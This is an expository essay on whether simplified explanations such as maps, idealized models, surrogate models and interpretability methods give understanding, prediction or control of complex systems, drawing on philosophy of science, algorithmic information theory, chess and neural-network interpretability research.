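# Whether a simplified explanation of a complex system gives understanding and control

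## What is being asked

People explain complex systems with simpler accounts, such as a law, a set of rules, or a diagram with a few labelled parts. Leaving things out makes such an account helpful, but can also make it misleading. Philosophers of science have long asked when a simpler account lets people understand a system, and when it lets them predict or control it. Researchers trying to explain artificial neural networks now face the same question, with the advantage that they can often test an explanation by experiment.

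The map of the London Underground is an ordinary example. Harry Beck sketched it in 1931 using a few rules: lines run only vertically, horizontally or at 45 degrees, the centre is enlarged, and nothing above ground appears except the Thames. The track between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate runs north to south, but the map shows it running east to west. *Mind the Map!* (Guo, 2010) reports that the map represents only about four percent of the variation in the real spatial relations. Passengers can still use it to find where to change trains, and a map drawn to scale would be harder to read. But the distortions matter to a visitor deciding whether to take the train at all. *New Tube map launched to help get Londoners walking*, from the city's transport authority, TfL, reports that Leicester Square and Covent Garden are 400 steps apart, a four-minute walk, and that many people do not realise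 how close some stations are.

Guo also estimated how much passengers rely on the distorted distances. The study used 18,894 trips from a survey of 1998 to 2005, reconstructed the other routes open to each passenger, and fitted a statistical model of the choice. Passengers were about 0.4 percent less likely to choose a route that looked 10 percent longer on the map, and about 0.2 percent less likely to choose one that took 10 percent longer to travel. Both effects are small, and the alternative routes are partly guesswork, since the survey recorded only the route each passenger took. Still, distance on the map had about twice the effect of real travel time. Among people who rode at least five days a week the ratio was still 1.69, so daily experience weakened the map's influence but did not remove it.

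In this case, the Underground is the original, the system that someone wants to explain. The map is a simplification, an account that leaves out or alters part of the original so that a person can grasp it. The map does not show which questions it cannot answer. TfL's remedy was to publish more maps, including *Walking between stations on the same line* (2025), which gives the walking times in minutes.

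An explanation can contain falsehoods and still be useful. Scientists use idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods that they keep because they help. The ideal gas law is a standard example. *SIDEs* (2024), a paper on explanations of AI systems, contrasts that law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distorted the result people wanted from the model, because it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms. The modellers' assumption later had to be dropped.

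### Four things an explanation may give

An explanation may give someone the ability to predict something, the ability to control it, knowledge of why it happens, or the feeling of understanding it. These often occur together, so it is easy to take one as evidence of the others.

Prediction means correctly saying what the original system will do in a new case. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* discusses a statistical model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was presumably correct for the patients in the data, because doctors had treated those with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withdraw the care that had kept their risk low. Its staff would have good predictions about past practice, but they would not know why the predictions were good and would have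 a poor basis for action.

Control means changing the original system so that it behaves as intended, without unwanted side effects. Gardeners have a good deal of control over their plants. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* that a person can grow a tomato plant by planting a seed, watering it and weeding around it, without any idea of how the plant works. The gardener can also predict that the seed will produce tomatoes and not beans, but may not be able to predict how the plant will respond to a new soil or a new disease.

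A person can also know why something happens with almost no ability to predict or control it. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) describes a layperson who learns from a climate scientist that wildfires have become more frequent because of higher temperatures and drought. The layperson now knows something real about the cause but cannot predict where the next fire will start or prevent it.

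*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the feeling of understanding with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that supposedly played chess. Its builder, Wolfgang von Kempelen, showed audiences the gears, switches and pipes while a human chess master moved around inside to stay hidden. The tour of the machinery was the most convincing part of the show, but it did not explain how the Turk won its games.

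Understanding a system means grasping how its parts fit together well enough to answer new questions about it, including what would happen if something were different. Knowing one correct reason is not enough. Fleisher gives a similar account, in which a person grasps an explanation by accepting it and being able to use and manipulate the causal information it contains. According to Fleisher, philosophers largely agree that understanding comes in degrees and that the "aha!" feeling does not amount to it. On this definition, understanding always gives some ability to predict. The layperson in the wildfire case, for example, can at least infer that a wetter climate would mean fewer fires.

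### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. In symbols, unit *j* responds when *w*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … > *θ*ⱼ. The first layer takes in the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or numbers that represent words. The last layer produces the output, such as the label "cat" or a guess at the next word. The layers in between are called "hidden" because they exchange signals only with other units.

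A separate algorithm sets the weights of a language model. The developers start with random values, supply a huge quantity of text and set the task of predicting the next word. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the result to something grown rather than built. A programmer who writes software to add two numbers can point to the line that carries the one. A trained network may also add correctly, but there is no designer's plan showing where or how it does so.

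A neural network does come with a complete description. Anyone with access to it can read out every weight and record the activity of every unit for any input. Fleisher notes that developers know how the units work, how they connect and which training algorithm set the weights, but still do not know why the network does what it does. Size is part of the reason. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a strict standard of transparency called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, a hundred billion multiplications would take a person more than three thousand years, and large language models have billions or trillions of weights.

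Even a person patient enough to finish the network's arithmetic would have its answer but not the reason for it. The units also don't divide up the work as the parts of an engine do. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many separate clusters of components doing exactly the same thing, and that when researchers switched off a part, other components sometimes took over its functions.

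### Simplifications of a network

There are several kinds of simplified explanation, and they differ a good deal in what they keep from the original system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes them all as simpler computational accounts designed to answer chosen causal questions about a system.

A surrogate model, in the narrower and more usual sense, is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the original and then treat as an explanation of it. For an input *x*, the surrogate's output *M*(*x*) should approximate the original's output *f*(*x*). Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses surrogates that cover the original's behaviour as a whole and that non-experts can follow, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. Other surrogates cover a single decision. LIME, Fleisher's main example, takes one input and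 makes many altered copies of it, such as a photograph with different patches greyed out. It runs the original model on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the input. The formula shows which parts of the input mattered most. In one case, researchers used LIME to find that a classifier that reliably separated wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the pictures.

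Unlike LIME, which never looks inside the network, mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations within it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as explaining how organised causal interactions among parts produce the behaviour, and counts showing where to intervene as a key virtue of such explanations. The parts are usually features, which are directions or patterns in the network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The paper warns that "feature" is also used for the thing represented, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean a pattern of activity or a property of the input.

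To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the original network's activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparseness, but not readability. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and proposes a label. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a label may predict when the feature becomes active but describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature does.

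A circuit is a small set of connected parts that researchers claim carries out one task. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a question that takes two steps to answer. They traced a path on which a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

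The newest kind of simplification consists of ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a piece of internal activity into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Anthropic reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. In the Claude models the researchers examined, the reconstructions recovered about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity. Šekrst and Geld object that this score measures whether a sentence contains enough information to identify a state, and that a sentence can do so while misdescribing what the state does.

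### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a simplification matches what the original computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on explanations written by people may produce highly plausible comments on another model's decisions, with no guarantee that the comments have anything to do with how the model reached them. The danger is clearest in court, where a judge might rely on a plausible but unfaithful reason for the prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but not convincing to people.

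Faithfulness is hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem, because researchers have only indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. A common measure is whether an explanation gives the same outputs as the original system. LIME's formula, for example, counts as faithful near a given input if it assigns the same labels as the original there. But two quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test. This problem applies to the Dallas experiment, because the researchers traced their path through a substitute network, trained to imitate Claude and built so that its parts were visible. The swap is better evidence than matching outputs, since "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, and a substitute that misrepresented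 the computation would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. Even so, as Šekrst and Geld observe, the features the researchers manipulated belonged to the substitute.

Scholars disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Some critics hold that a surrogate offers only a rationalization if it works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent their targets, yet people gain real understanding from them. This still leaves open why a given surrogate counts as an explanation of the original at all, which *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) identifies as a relevant issue for the field.

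### Understanding a model and understanding the world

A scientist who trains a network on data about a disease may want to understand the network or the disease, and understanding one does not ensure understanding the other. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish reliability, which compares the model's predictions with outcomes in the world, from faithfulness, which compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes, and Oh and Jin argue that this gap would remain even if both reliability and faithfulness were perfect.

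A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model, for example, would show that asthma lowers the estimated risk. That would be badly wrong as a claim about what asthma does to a patient with pneumonia, however well the model predicted deaths under the treatment patients then received. Sullivan, a philosopher of science, notes that such models may rest on loose correlations or complex computations far removed from the causes at work in the systems they model. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that theory or experiment from outside the model supports them. They also grant that reliably tracking outcomes may be enough if the only goal is prediction.

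### The apparent paradox

Two ingredients of the problem go back to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote in the 1680s that a law must be simpler than the facts it covers and that people often reason with signs whose meanings they do not call to mind. The modern question about simplifications is not one that he asked. It has the look of a paradox:

People turn to a simplified explanation when a system is too complex for them to understand. But they seem to need to understand the system to know what the explanation stands for and whether it leaves out anything that matters.

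One view is that understanding a system just means having a shorter account from which its behaviour follows. Another is that a person can know all the rules of a system without understanding it, as a beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and foresee very little of any game. A third is that, paradoxically, people can understand a simplification only through the original. The last is that people can predict and control a system without understanding it.

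## The view that a shorter account is what understanding consists in

The best-known illustration of this view comes from Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), translated in his *Philosophical Essays* (1989). Leibniz asked whether God ever acts without order, and answered that nobody can even imagine a world without it. He maintained that if someone jots down points at random on a sheet of paper, some geometrical line that follows one constant rule will pass through all of them in the order they were drawn. The contours of any face also follow such a rule. Since some rule fits any set of facts, finding one is no achievement.

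Whether something seems regular depends on how complicated its rule is. Leibniz wrote that when a rule is extremely complex, whatever obeys it passes for irregular. He held that God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena", much as a learned author fits the greatest number of truths into the smallest volume. Although God creates without effort, Leibniz compared independent decrees to expenses, which a wise creator avoids multiplying.

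Leibniz was describing the perfection of the world, not defining understanding. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity*, quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who in 1932 concluded from Leibniz's passage that the idea of a natural law is empty if laws may be as complicated as one likes. Chaitin goes further and holds that understanding is compression. In his view, to understand many facts is to have something much shorter from which they all follow.

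### Three coefficients and a thousand

If 1,000 points, one for each whole number *x* from 1 to 1,000, all lie on the parabola *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², the three coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* are enough to reproduce them. The coefficients can also be used to calculate the height of the next point, at *x* = 1,001, and how the curve would change if *c* were doubled.

Now take 1,000 points whose heights came out of a lottery machine. A curve still passes through them, and a formula named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange builds it with one term for each point:

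*P*(*x*) = *y*₁*L*₁(*x*) + *y*₂*L*₂(*x*) + … + *y*₁₀₀₀*L*₁₀₀₀(*x*)

Each *L* is a polynomial that equals 1 at its own point and 0 at the other 999, so the sum has the right height at every point. This explains nothing, because the formula just restates the heights *y*₁ to *y*₁₀₀₀. It has 1,000 coefficients when multiplied out, and if the 500th height had been different, another formula of the same length would have fitted just as well. Its value at 1,001 does not help predict the lottery machine's next output.

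Other curves fit the observations as perfectly as the parabola does. The product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 1,000) is zero at every observed point, so adding any multiple of it to the parabola leaves the fit unchanged. With the right multiple, the new curve passes through any chosen height at 1,001. Ruling out these curves requires a criterion beyond fit, such as a preference for short formulas.

Chaitin argues in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* that a law must be simpler than the data it covers. He notes in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that a theory exactly as large as the data always exists, so having one is useless.

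### Measuring length

Counting coefficients is a rough way to measure length, because a single coefficient with enough digits could hold all 1,000 heights strung end to end. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently arrived at a better measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data *x* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x* and stops:

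*K*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program *p* for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

In *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory*, Chaitin treats a theory of *x* as a program that calculates *x* on a fixed general-purpose computer, so the complexity of *x* is the size of its simplest theory. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

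Compressible data are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. By this measure, almost every world that God might have created would count as irregular.

Chaitin acknowledges that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a huge body of data but may matter a great deal for a short explanation. He also acknowledges that the measure ignores a program's running time, even when it is astronomical.

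There is also no general way to know that an account is the shortest. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no shorter one in the same language gives the same output. Suppose a mathematical theory could prove that some program *P*, much longer than the theory itself, was elegant. Someone could write a short routine that works through the theory's proofs until it reaches that proof, and then runs *P*. The theory and the routine together would be shorter than *P* and give the same output, so *P* would not be elegant. A scientist may therefore have the shortest possible explanation of something and be unable to prove that it is the shortest.

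Other critics doubt that the world is simple. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought it rash to rely on simplicity in biology, and a group of earth scientists who called the scientific taste for it largely an inheritance of seventeenth-century theology. That description fits Leibniz, who expected simple laws because he believed in God's wisdom. Chaitin allows that the emphasis on simplicity may reflect the human mind more than the universe. This concession doesn't undermine his claim about understanding, which implies that nobody will understand a part of nature that has no short description. But he can no longer assume that the shortest account of the facts is also the true one.

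Compression alone is not enough for understanding, either. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand, which is plausible but would be circular as a definition of understanding. An account can also be too short to explain anything. Leibniz wrote that explaining bodies by their "forms" is like saying that a clock has a quality of "clockness". This is far shorter than an account of the gears, but nothing follows from it. He added that it would do for someone who buys a clock and leaves its care to another person. By contrast, the formula for the parabola is short, and a person can use it to work out heights that nobody has measured and see what each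 coefficient does.

### Patterns with exceptions

Few systems obey a short rule exactly. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) extends the idea to cases where the rule is only roughly right. He printed several small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make a row of bars. He had the printing program flip some of the dots at random. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine exceptions adds roughly ninety bits to the short description of the bars. In the worst picture, the noise had destroyed the bars, and describing them saved nothing.

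According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has thought of that description. The pattern is therefore a fact about the data, but the choice of description still depends on what a person wants. Someone who needs an exact copy will list every error, while someone else may want only the bars and the error rate, or may ignore the errors altogether.

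Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown, who has found some order in what Jones calls noise, makes fewer mistakes but works much harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, and Jones may even do better because he has time to place more bets.

A second example shows how much work a rough description can save. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every square on a grid is either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three is on in the next state, and every other square is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the next state with certainty. Certain groups of squares, called gliders, travel across the grid and return to their original shape every four steps. An engineer could in principle assemble gliders and other groups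 of squares into a working computer. Dennett reports an estimate that a version able to copy itself would need about ten trillion squares, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. An observer could calculate the state of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps, or work out White's best move and predict the squares from that. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it is the only method a person could use.

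Dennett's example shows a weakness in Chaitin's measure. The rule of the game and the starting position give an exact account of everything that happens on the grid, and this account is far shorter than a full record. But a person could do almost nothing with it, because the calculation would take too long. The account in terms of chess leaves out nearly everything and is sometimes wrong, but it gives the observer some grasp of what is going on. A useful theory of understanding therefore has to consider how much work an account takes to use, as well as its length, and allow for errors in the account.

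Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn the exchange of accuracy for simplicity into a score for an explanation *E*:

*hv*(*E*) = log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

The first term is higher when *E* makes the observed data more probable, and *k* measures how complex *E* is. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit would raise its score. With the logarithm in base 2 and *k* in bits, the score is highest when the combined length of the explanation and its list of exceptions is shortest, which is how Dennett describes his bars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that "simple" can mean positing few things, taking few words to state, or having a short program, and that these measures may rank explanations differently.

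The length of an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. Dennett notes that readers of English recall a sentence about a frightened cat much more easily than the same letters out of order, because they already know the words. The philosopher Martínez has derived a test for real patterns from a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given some other information. If that information stands for what a person already knows, the same explanation can be short for an expert and long for a beginner.

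### Accounts that are false on purpose

Dennett sees idealized models in science as another case of giving up some accuracy for ease of use. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, because the calculations are easier and the errors rarely matter. But idealizations include deliberate falsehoods as well as leaving out exceptions, and philosophers disagree about how such falsehoods can help anyone understand.

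Michael Strevens holds that an idealization marks what makes no difference to the result being explained. For example, one standard derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide, although real molecules collide constantly. Strevens takes the assumption as a way of telling the reader, correctly, that collisions do not matter to the law. His account suggests that an idealization can be tested by putting the missing detail back. If the result stays the same, the idealization was harmless. The Dutch nitrogen model failed this test on the question people cared about, because its five-kilometre limit on pollution from roads changed the share attributed to farms.

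Angela Potochnik is more permissive. She argues that most things scientists study have many causes and people have limited minds, so scientists pick out one causal pattern at a time and misrepresent the rest. Their account still gives understanding if it shows the pattern they wanted to know about, even if what they ignore makes a large difference to the particular case, and they need not plan to correct it later. Catherine Elgin argues that an account can be "true enough" for its purpose. Oh and Jin summarise her as holding that whether a representation is acceptable depends on the larger body of argument, explanation or theory it belongs to. She also thinks some falsehoods draw attention to a feature of the world so well that no true statement could replace them without loss.

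Other philosophers hold that understanding must rest on truths. An astrologer may have a compact system that covers many events, and may feel that it all fits together, but does not understand why people fall ill. These philosophers say that what someone understands through the ideal gas model, such as how pressure depends on volume, is true, and that the model's false assumptions only make it easier to reach.

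The astrologer is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that brevity and coherence are enough for understanding. It is less of a problem for Strevens, who can agree that the message of an idealization must be true. Elgin and Potochnik have to explain what makes a scientific falsehood better than an astrological one, and the natural answer is that the scientific account gets something right about what depends on what. If so, their views are closer to Strevens's than they seem, because all three need to know whether a falsehood changes the answer to the question being asked. It is a further question whether a person can know that without knowing what the account left out.

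### Networks that contain explanations

Sullivan brought this debate to machine learning in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which argues against this view. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. Without such evidence, a simple idealized model would give little more understanding than a large, opaque network. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations.

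Fleisher's defence of idealized explanations covers LIME, whose linear formula can show how a decision depends on the input even though the network is not linear. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan asks when such a distortion is a successful idealization and when it is deceptive. She finds that leading methods of scoring the importance of inputs, the family to which LIME belongs, fall short as idealizations, as do explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the decision to change. Fleisher's defence shows that such methods could give understanding, but showing that a particular explanation does so requires a test like Sullivan's.

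Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a more ambitious claim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network already contains explanations, which researchers can extract. The world has regularities, and so do data about it. A network that performs well on new cases must have captured some of these regularities, and its internal computations are, in effect, an account of how it gets from the input to the answer. A network trained on scrambled data may memorise all its answers, like the curve with 1,000 coefficients, but it never learns to generalise.

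This means that an explanation of a network can be right or wrong. It is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activity it predicts at each layer closely matches the activity that occurs there. This is a stricter standard than giving the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that networks may also use memorised answers or bundles of faulty rules of thumb, in which case a faithful explanation may not be interesting.

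Their argument makes it plausible that there is something to extract, but not that it will be short. A good compression of the data may itself be hard to compress. Chaitin shows that this is true of elegant programs, which are the shortest programs that produce a given output. If a much shorter program could print an elegant one, printing and then running it would produce the same output from less code, so the printed program would not have been elegant. Judging by the duplicated parts that researchers find in them, real networks are nowhere near that limit, and an explanation may also leave out detail. Researchers would have to measure how far they can shorten a network in practice.

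Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry that a network may use concepts that people cannot grasp. Some of its concepts may be unfamiliar but teachable, while others, which they call alien concepts, would be impossible to translate into human terms. If the network's behaviour depended on many alien concepts, interpretability would have little prospect of success. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that it does not. The strong form is that "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class" is "human-understandable". The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids to understand it.

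Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave others to define an explanatory complexity class. They suggest an analogy with computers, since any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The analogy would support the principle only if something similar held for understanding, which is the point at issue. A person who spent three thousand years working through a network's multiplications would be simulating it, but would be no wiser about why it gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider the weak form indispensable, because interpretability research cannot succeed unless it is true.

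### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin argue that even if researchers had a short and faithful account of a network that predicts well, they would still not know how the world is structured. Their argument uses three cases, in which the network agrees with the world more and more closely.

In the first case, a 2021 study, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out test images. Maps of what influenced their output highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The maps were accurate, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals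 the networks lost about half their performance. The maps showed the markers in the same way as the signs of disease, and people could tell them apart only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second case, the misleading clue holds everywhere anyone can test it. For example, patients with the disease might always lie differently for the X-ray. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions on every available image, and more images of the same kind would not help tell them apart. An image of one sick patient lying the way healthy patients do would distinguish them. Since no such patient appears without intervention, researchers have to alter an image or find a ward where everyone lies the same way, and both require already knowing something about the disease.

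The third case removes the misleading clue. Two networks agree with the world on every possible input, so both are perfectly reliable, but only one works as the world does. A perfectly faithful explanation is available for each. A scientist who takes one of these explanations for a description of the world may be right, but only by luck. Oh and Jin anticipate the reply that engineers could allow only networks with the correct causal structure. They answer that the engineers would then have put the structure in themselves and could not claim to have discovered it.

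The argument is sound, but it applies only to conclusions about the world. Someone who wants to predict or change the network needs a description of the network itself, which is what a faithful account gives. The X-ray maps served this purpose well because they showed what the networks relied on.

A defender of compression might use length to choose between two models that fit equally well. Length settled the choice between the parabola and its rivals, but in the X-ray case it could easily favour the wrong model, because a rule about a marker in the corner of an image is much shorter than a description of diseased lungs. Leibniz had a reason to trust the shorter rule, since he believed that God had chosen the world with the simplest hypotheses. Anyone who doesn't share that belief needs other evidence that a short account describes the structure of the world, such as an experiment on the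 disease itself or a theory with independent support.

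## The view that knowing the rules is not understanding the game

A short account of a system can be true and complete and still leave people unable to say what the system will do next. In *Six Easy Pieces*, a reprint of some of his introductory lectures, the physicist Richard Feynman (2011) compared nature to a great chess game played by gods, which people may only watch. If they watch for long enough, they may work out some of the rules, which are what Feynman meant by fundamental physics. But someone who knew every rule might still not understand why a player made a particular move, because the game is too complicated and human minds are limited. People who take up chess learn the rules easily, but they often find it hard to pick the best move or to see why an opponent moved as he did.

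Feynman thought nature was much harder to follow than chess, because almost every real situation is too complicated to follow using the rules alone. He still said that physicists "understand" nature if they know the rules, but he put the word in quotation marks. The comparison can also support the stronger conclusion that a person can know all the rules of a system and hardly understand it, if understanding means being able to answer new questions about it.

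### Four accounts of chess

The rules of chess define which moves are legal. White has 20 possible first moves, 16 with pawns and four with knights. Someone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate and predict that no game will start with a queen move, but they cannot say which of the 20 moves a player will choose, or which is best.

The rules do settle which moves are best, and a method usually named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo finds them by working backwards. It starts with the positions in which the game is over and scores each one 1 if White has won, −1 if Black has won and 0 for a draw. It then looks for positions from which every legal move leads to a position that already has a score, and scores them too:

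*v*(position) = the highest *v* that one move can reach, if White is to move

*v*(position) = the lowest *v* that one move can reach, if Black is to move

Repeating this step eventually gives the opening position a score. A program that always moves to the position with the best score for its own side plays perfectly. This paragraph and the last describe nearly all of that program.

Nobody can run the program on a full game. There are 20 possible sequences after White's first move, 400 after Black's reply and 8,902 after White's second move. Even if players had only 20 choices at every turn, a game with 40 moves on each side could go in 20⁸⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁰⁴. Someone who understands the program can prove that perfect play by both sides always leads to the same result, but they cannot say whether that result is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. They also cannot say what the program's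 first move would be. They do know how to adapt the program. If stalemate counted as a win, they would only need to change the scores of some final positions.

Suppose an impossibly large computer ran the search and printed the best move for every position. The owner of this table could play perfectly by looking up each move, and could predict everything the program would do. But the table would contain no reasons for the moves, and if the rule about stalemate changed, the owner wouldn't know which entries were now wrong. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is very low, because the short search program prints it, provided the program chooses among equally good moves by some simple rule. But this doesn't make the table any easier to learn from.

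Players rely on rules of thumb instead. The best known values a queen at 9, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1. A beginner who adds up the values can judge roughly who is ahead, avoid bad exchanges and predict that an opponent will rarely give up a rook for a knight. But the values are sometimes badly wrong. Suppose Black's king stands in the corner behind its own pawns, with one free square beside it. White moves the queen to that square, giving check. A white knight guards the queen, so the king cannot take it and Black has to capture with a rook. White is now nine points worse off, but the rook blocks the king's last way out, and the knight gives checkmate on the next move.

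The piece values are the only one of these accounts that is false, but they help a person most in choosing a move. A queen is worth a lot because it can usually reach many squares, so a player who knows this can expect the values to mislead when pieces have little room or when a king is in danger. This knowledge gives the player some understanding of the game, and players can add to it by learning further ideas, including from chess programs. But nobody could have checked the values against the rules alone. Players trust them because they have worked in a great many games.

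### When there is no shortcut

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has argued that there is no shortcut for predicting what many systems will do. He calls such systems computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do after *n* steps is to go through the steps. Chess may be such a system, or it may only seem hard to foresee because nobody has found the right shortcut.

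Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, of which the Game of Life is one. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the first row has a single black cell, the pattern can spread by one cell on each side at every step, and working out *n* rows takes about *n*² small calculations.

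Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that some rules produce complicated pictures and still have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The picture is a set of triangles inside triangles, but whenever the number of steps is a power of two, only two black cells remain, one at each end of the pattern. Anyone can therefore write down the row after 1,024 steps immediately and skip about a million calculations. Rule 30 looks similar when written down. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour was, but not if both of these conditions hold. Its rows have no obvious structure, and Zwirn and Delahaye could see no reasonable way to skip ahead, though they leave open whether one exists.

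Zwirn and Delahaye call a system irreducible only if every program that predicts it has to go through approximately the same steps as the system itself. They allow for approximate steps because a program might go through a slightly altered copy of every step and correct the result at the end, which would not save any work. They prove that no program can reach step *n* of an irreducible system faster than a simulation does.

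Mathematicians have also proved limits on computational shortcuts. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in about *n*²(log *n*)² steps but not in *n*² steps by any machine of the same kind, so no general method can greatly speed up every program. But this does not show that rule 30 is irreducible, let alone the weather or a brain. Wolfram's claim that most complex systems are irreducible is a conjecture. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), he does not seem to take a position on whether shortcuts do not exist or are merely unknown.

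These theorems concern processes that can go on without limit. For any single finite question, there is a fast program that just prints the answer. For chess, that program is a complete table of moves, so chess on an ordinary board cannot be irreducible in the strict sense. This does not help a player, because somebody would first have to compute the table.

### Networks whose arithmetic is fully known

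A neural network is in some ways like Zermelo's perfect chess program. The network only multiplies and adds numbers, just as the program only compares scores, so a person could look at the weights and say that there is nothing left to explain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it a strange paradox that knowing a network's arithmetic does not obviously help anyone predict or control it.

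The comparison with chess also suggests a problem that interpretability research could face even if it succeeds. Suppose researchers rewrote a whole network as circuits that were each easy for a person to follow. If there were millions of circuits and the network's answer depended on how they interacted, someone who understood every circuit might understand the network no better than a beginner who knows how every piece moves understands chess.

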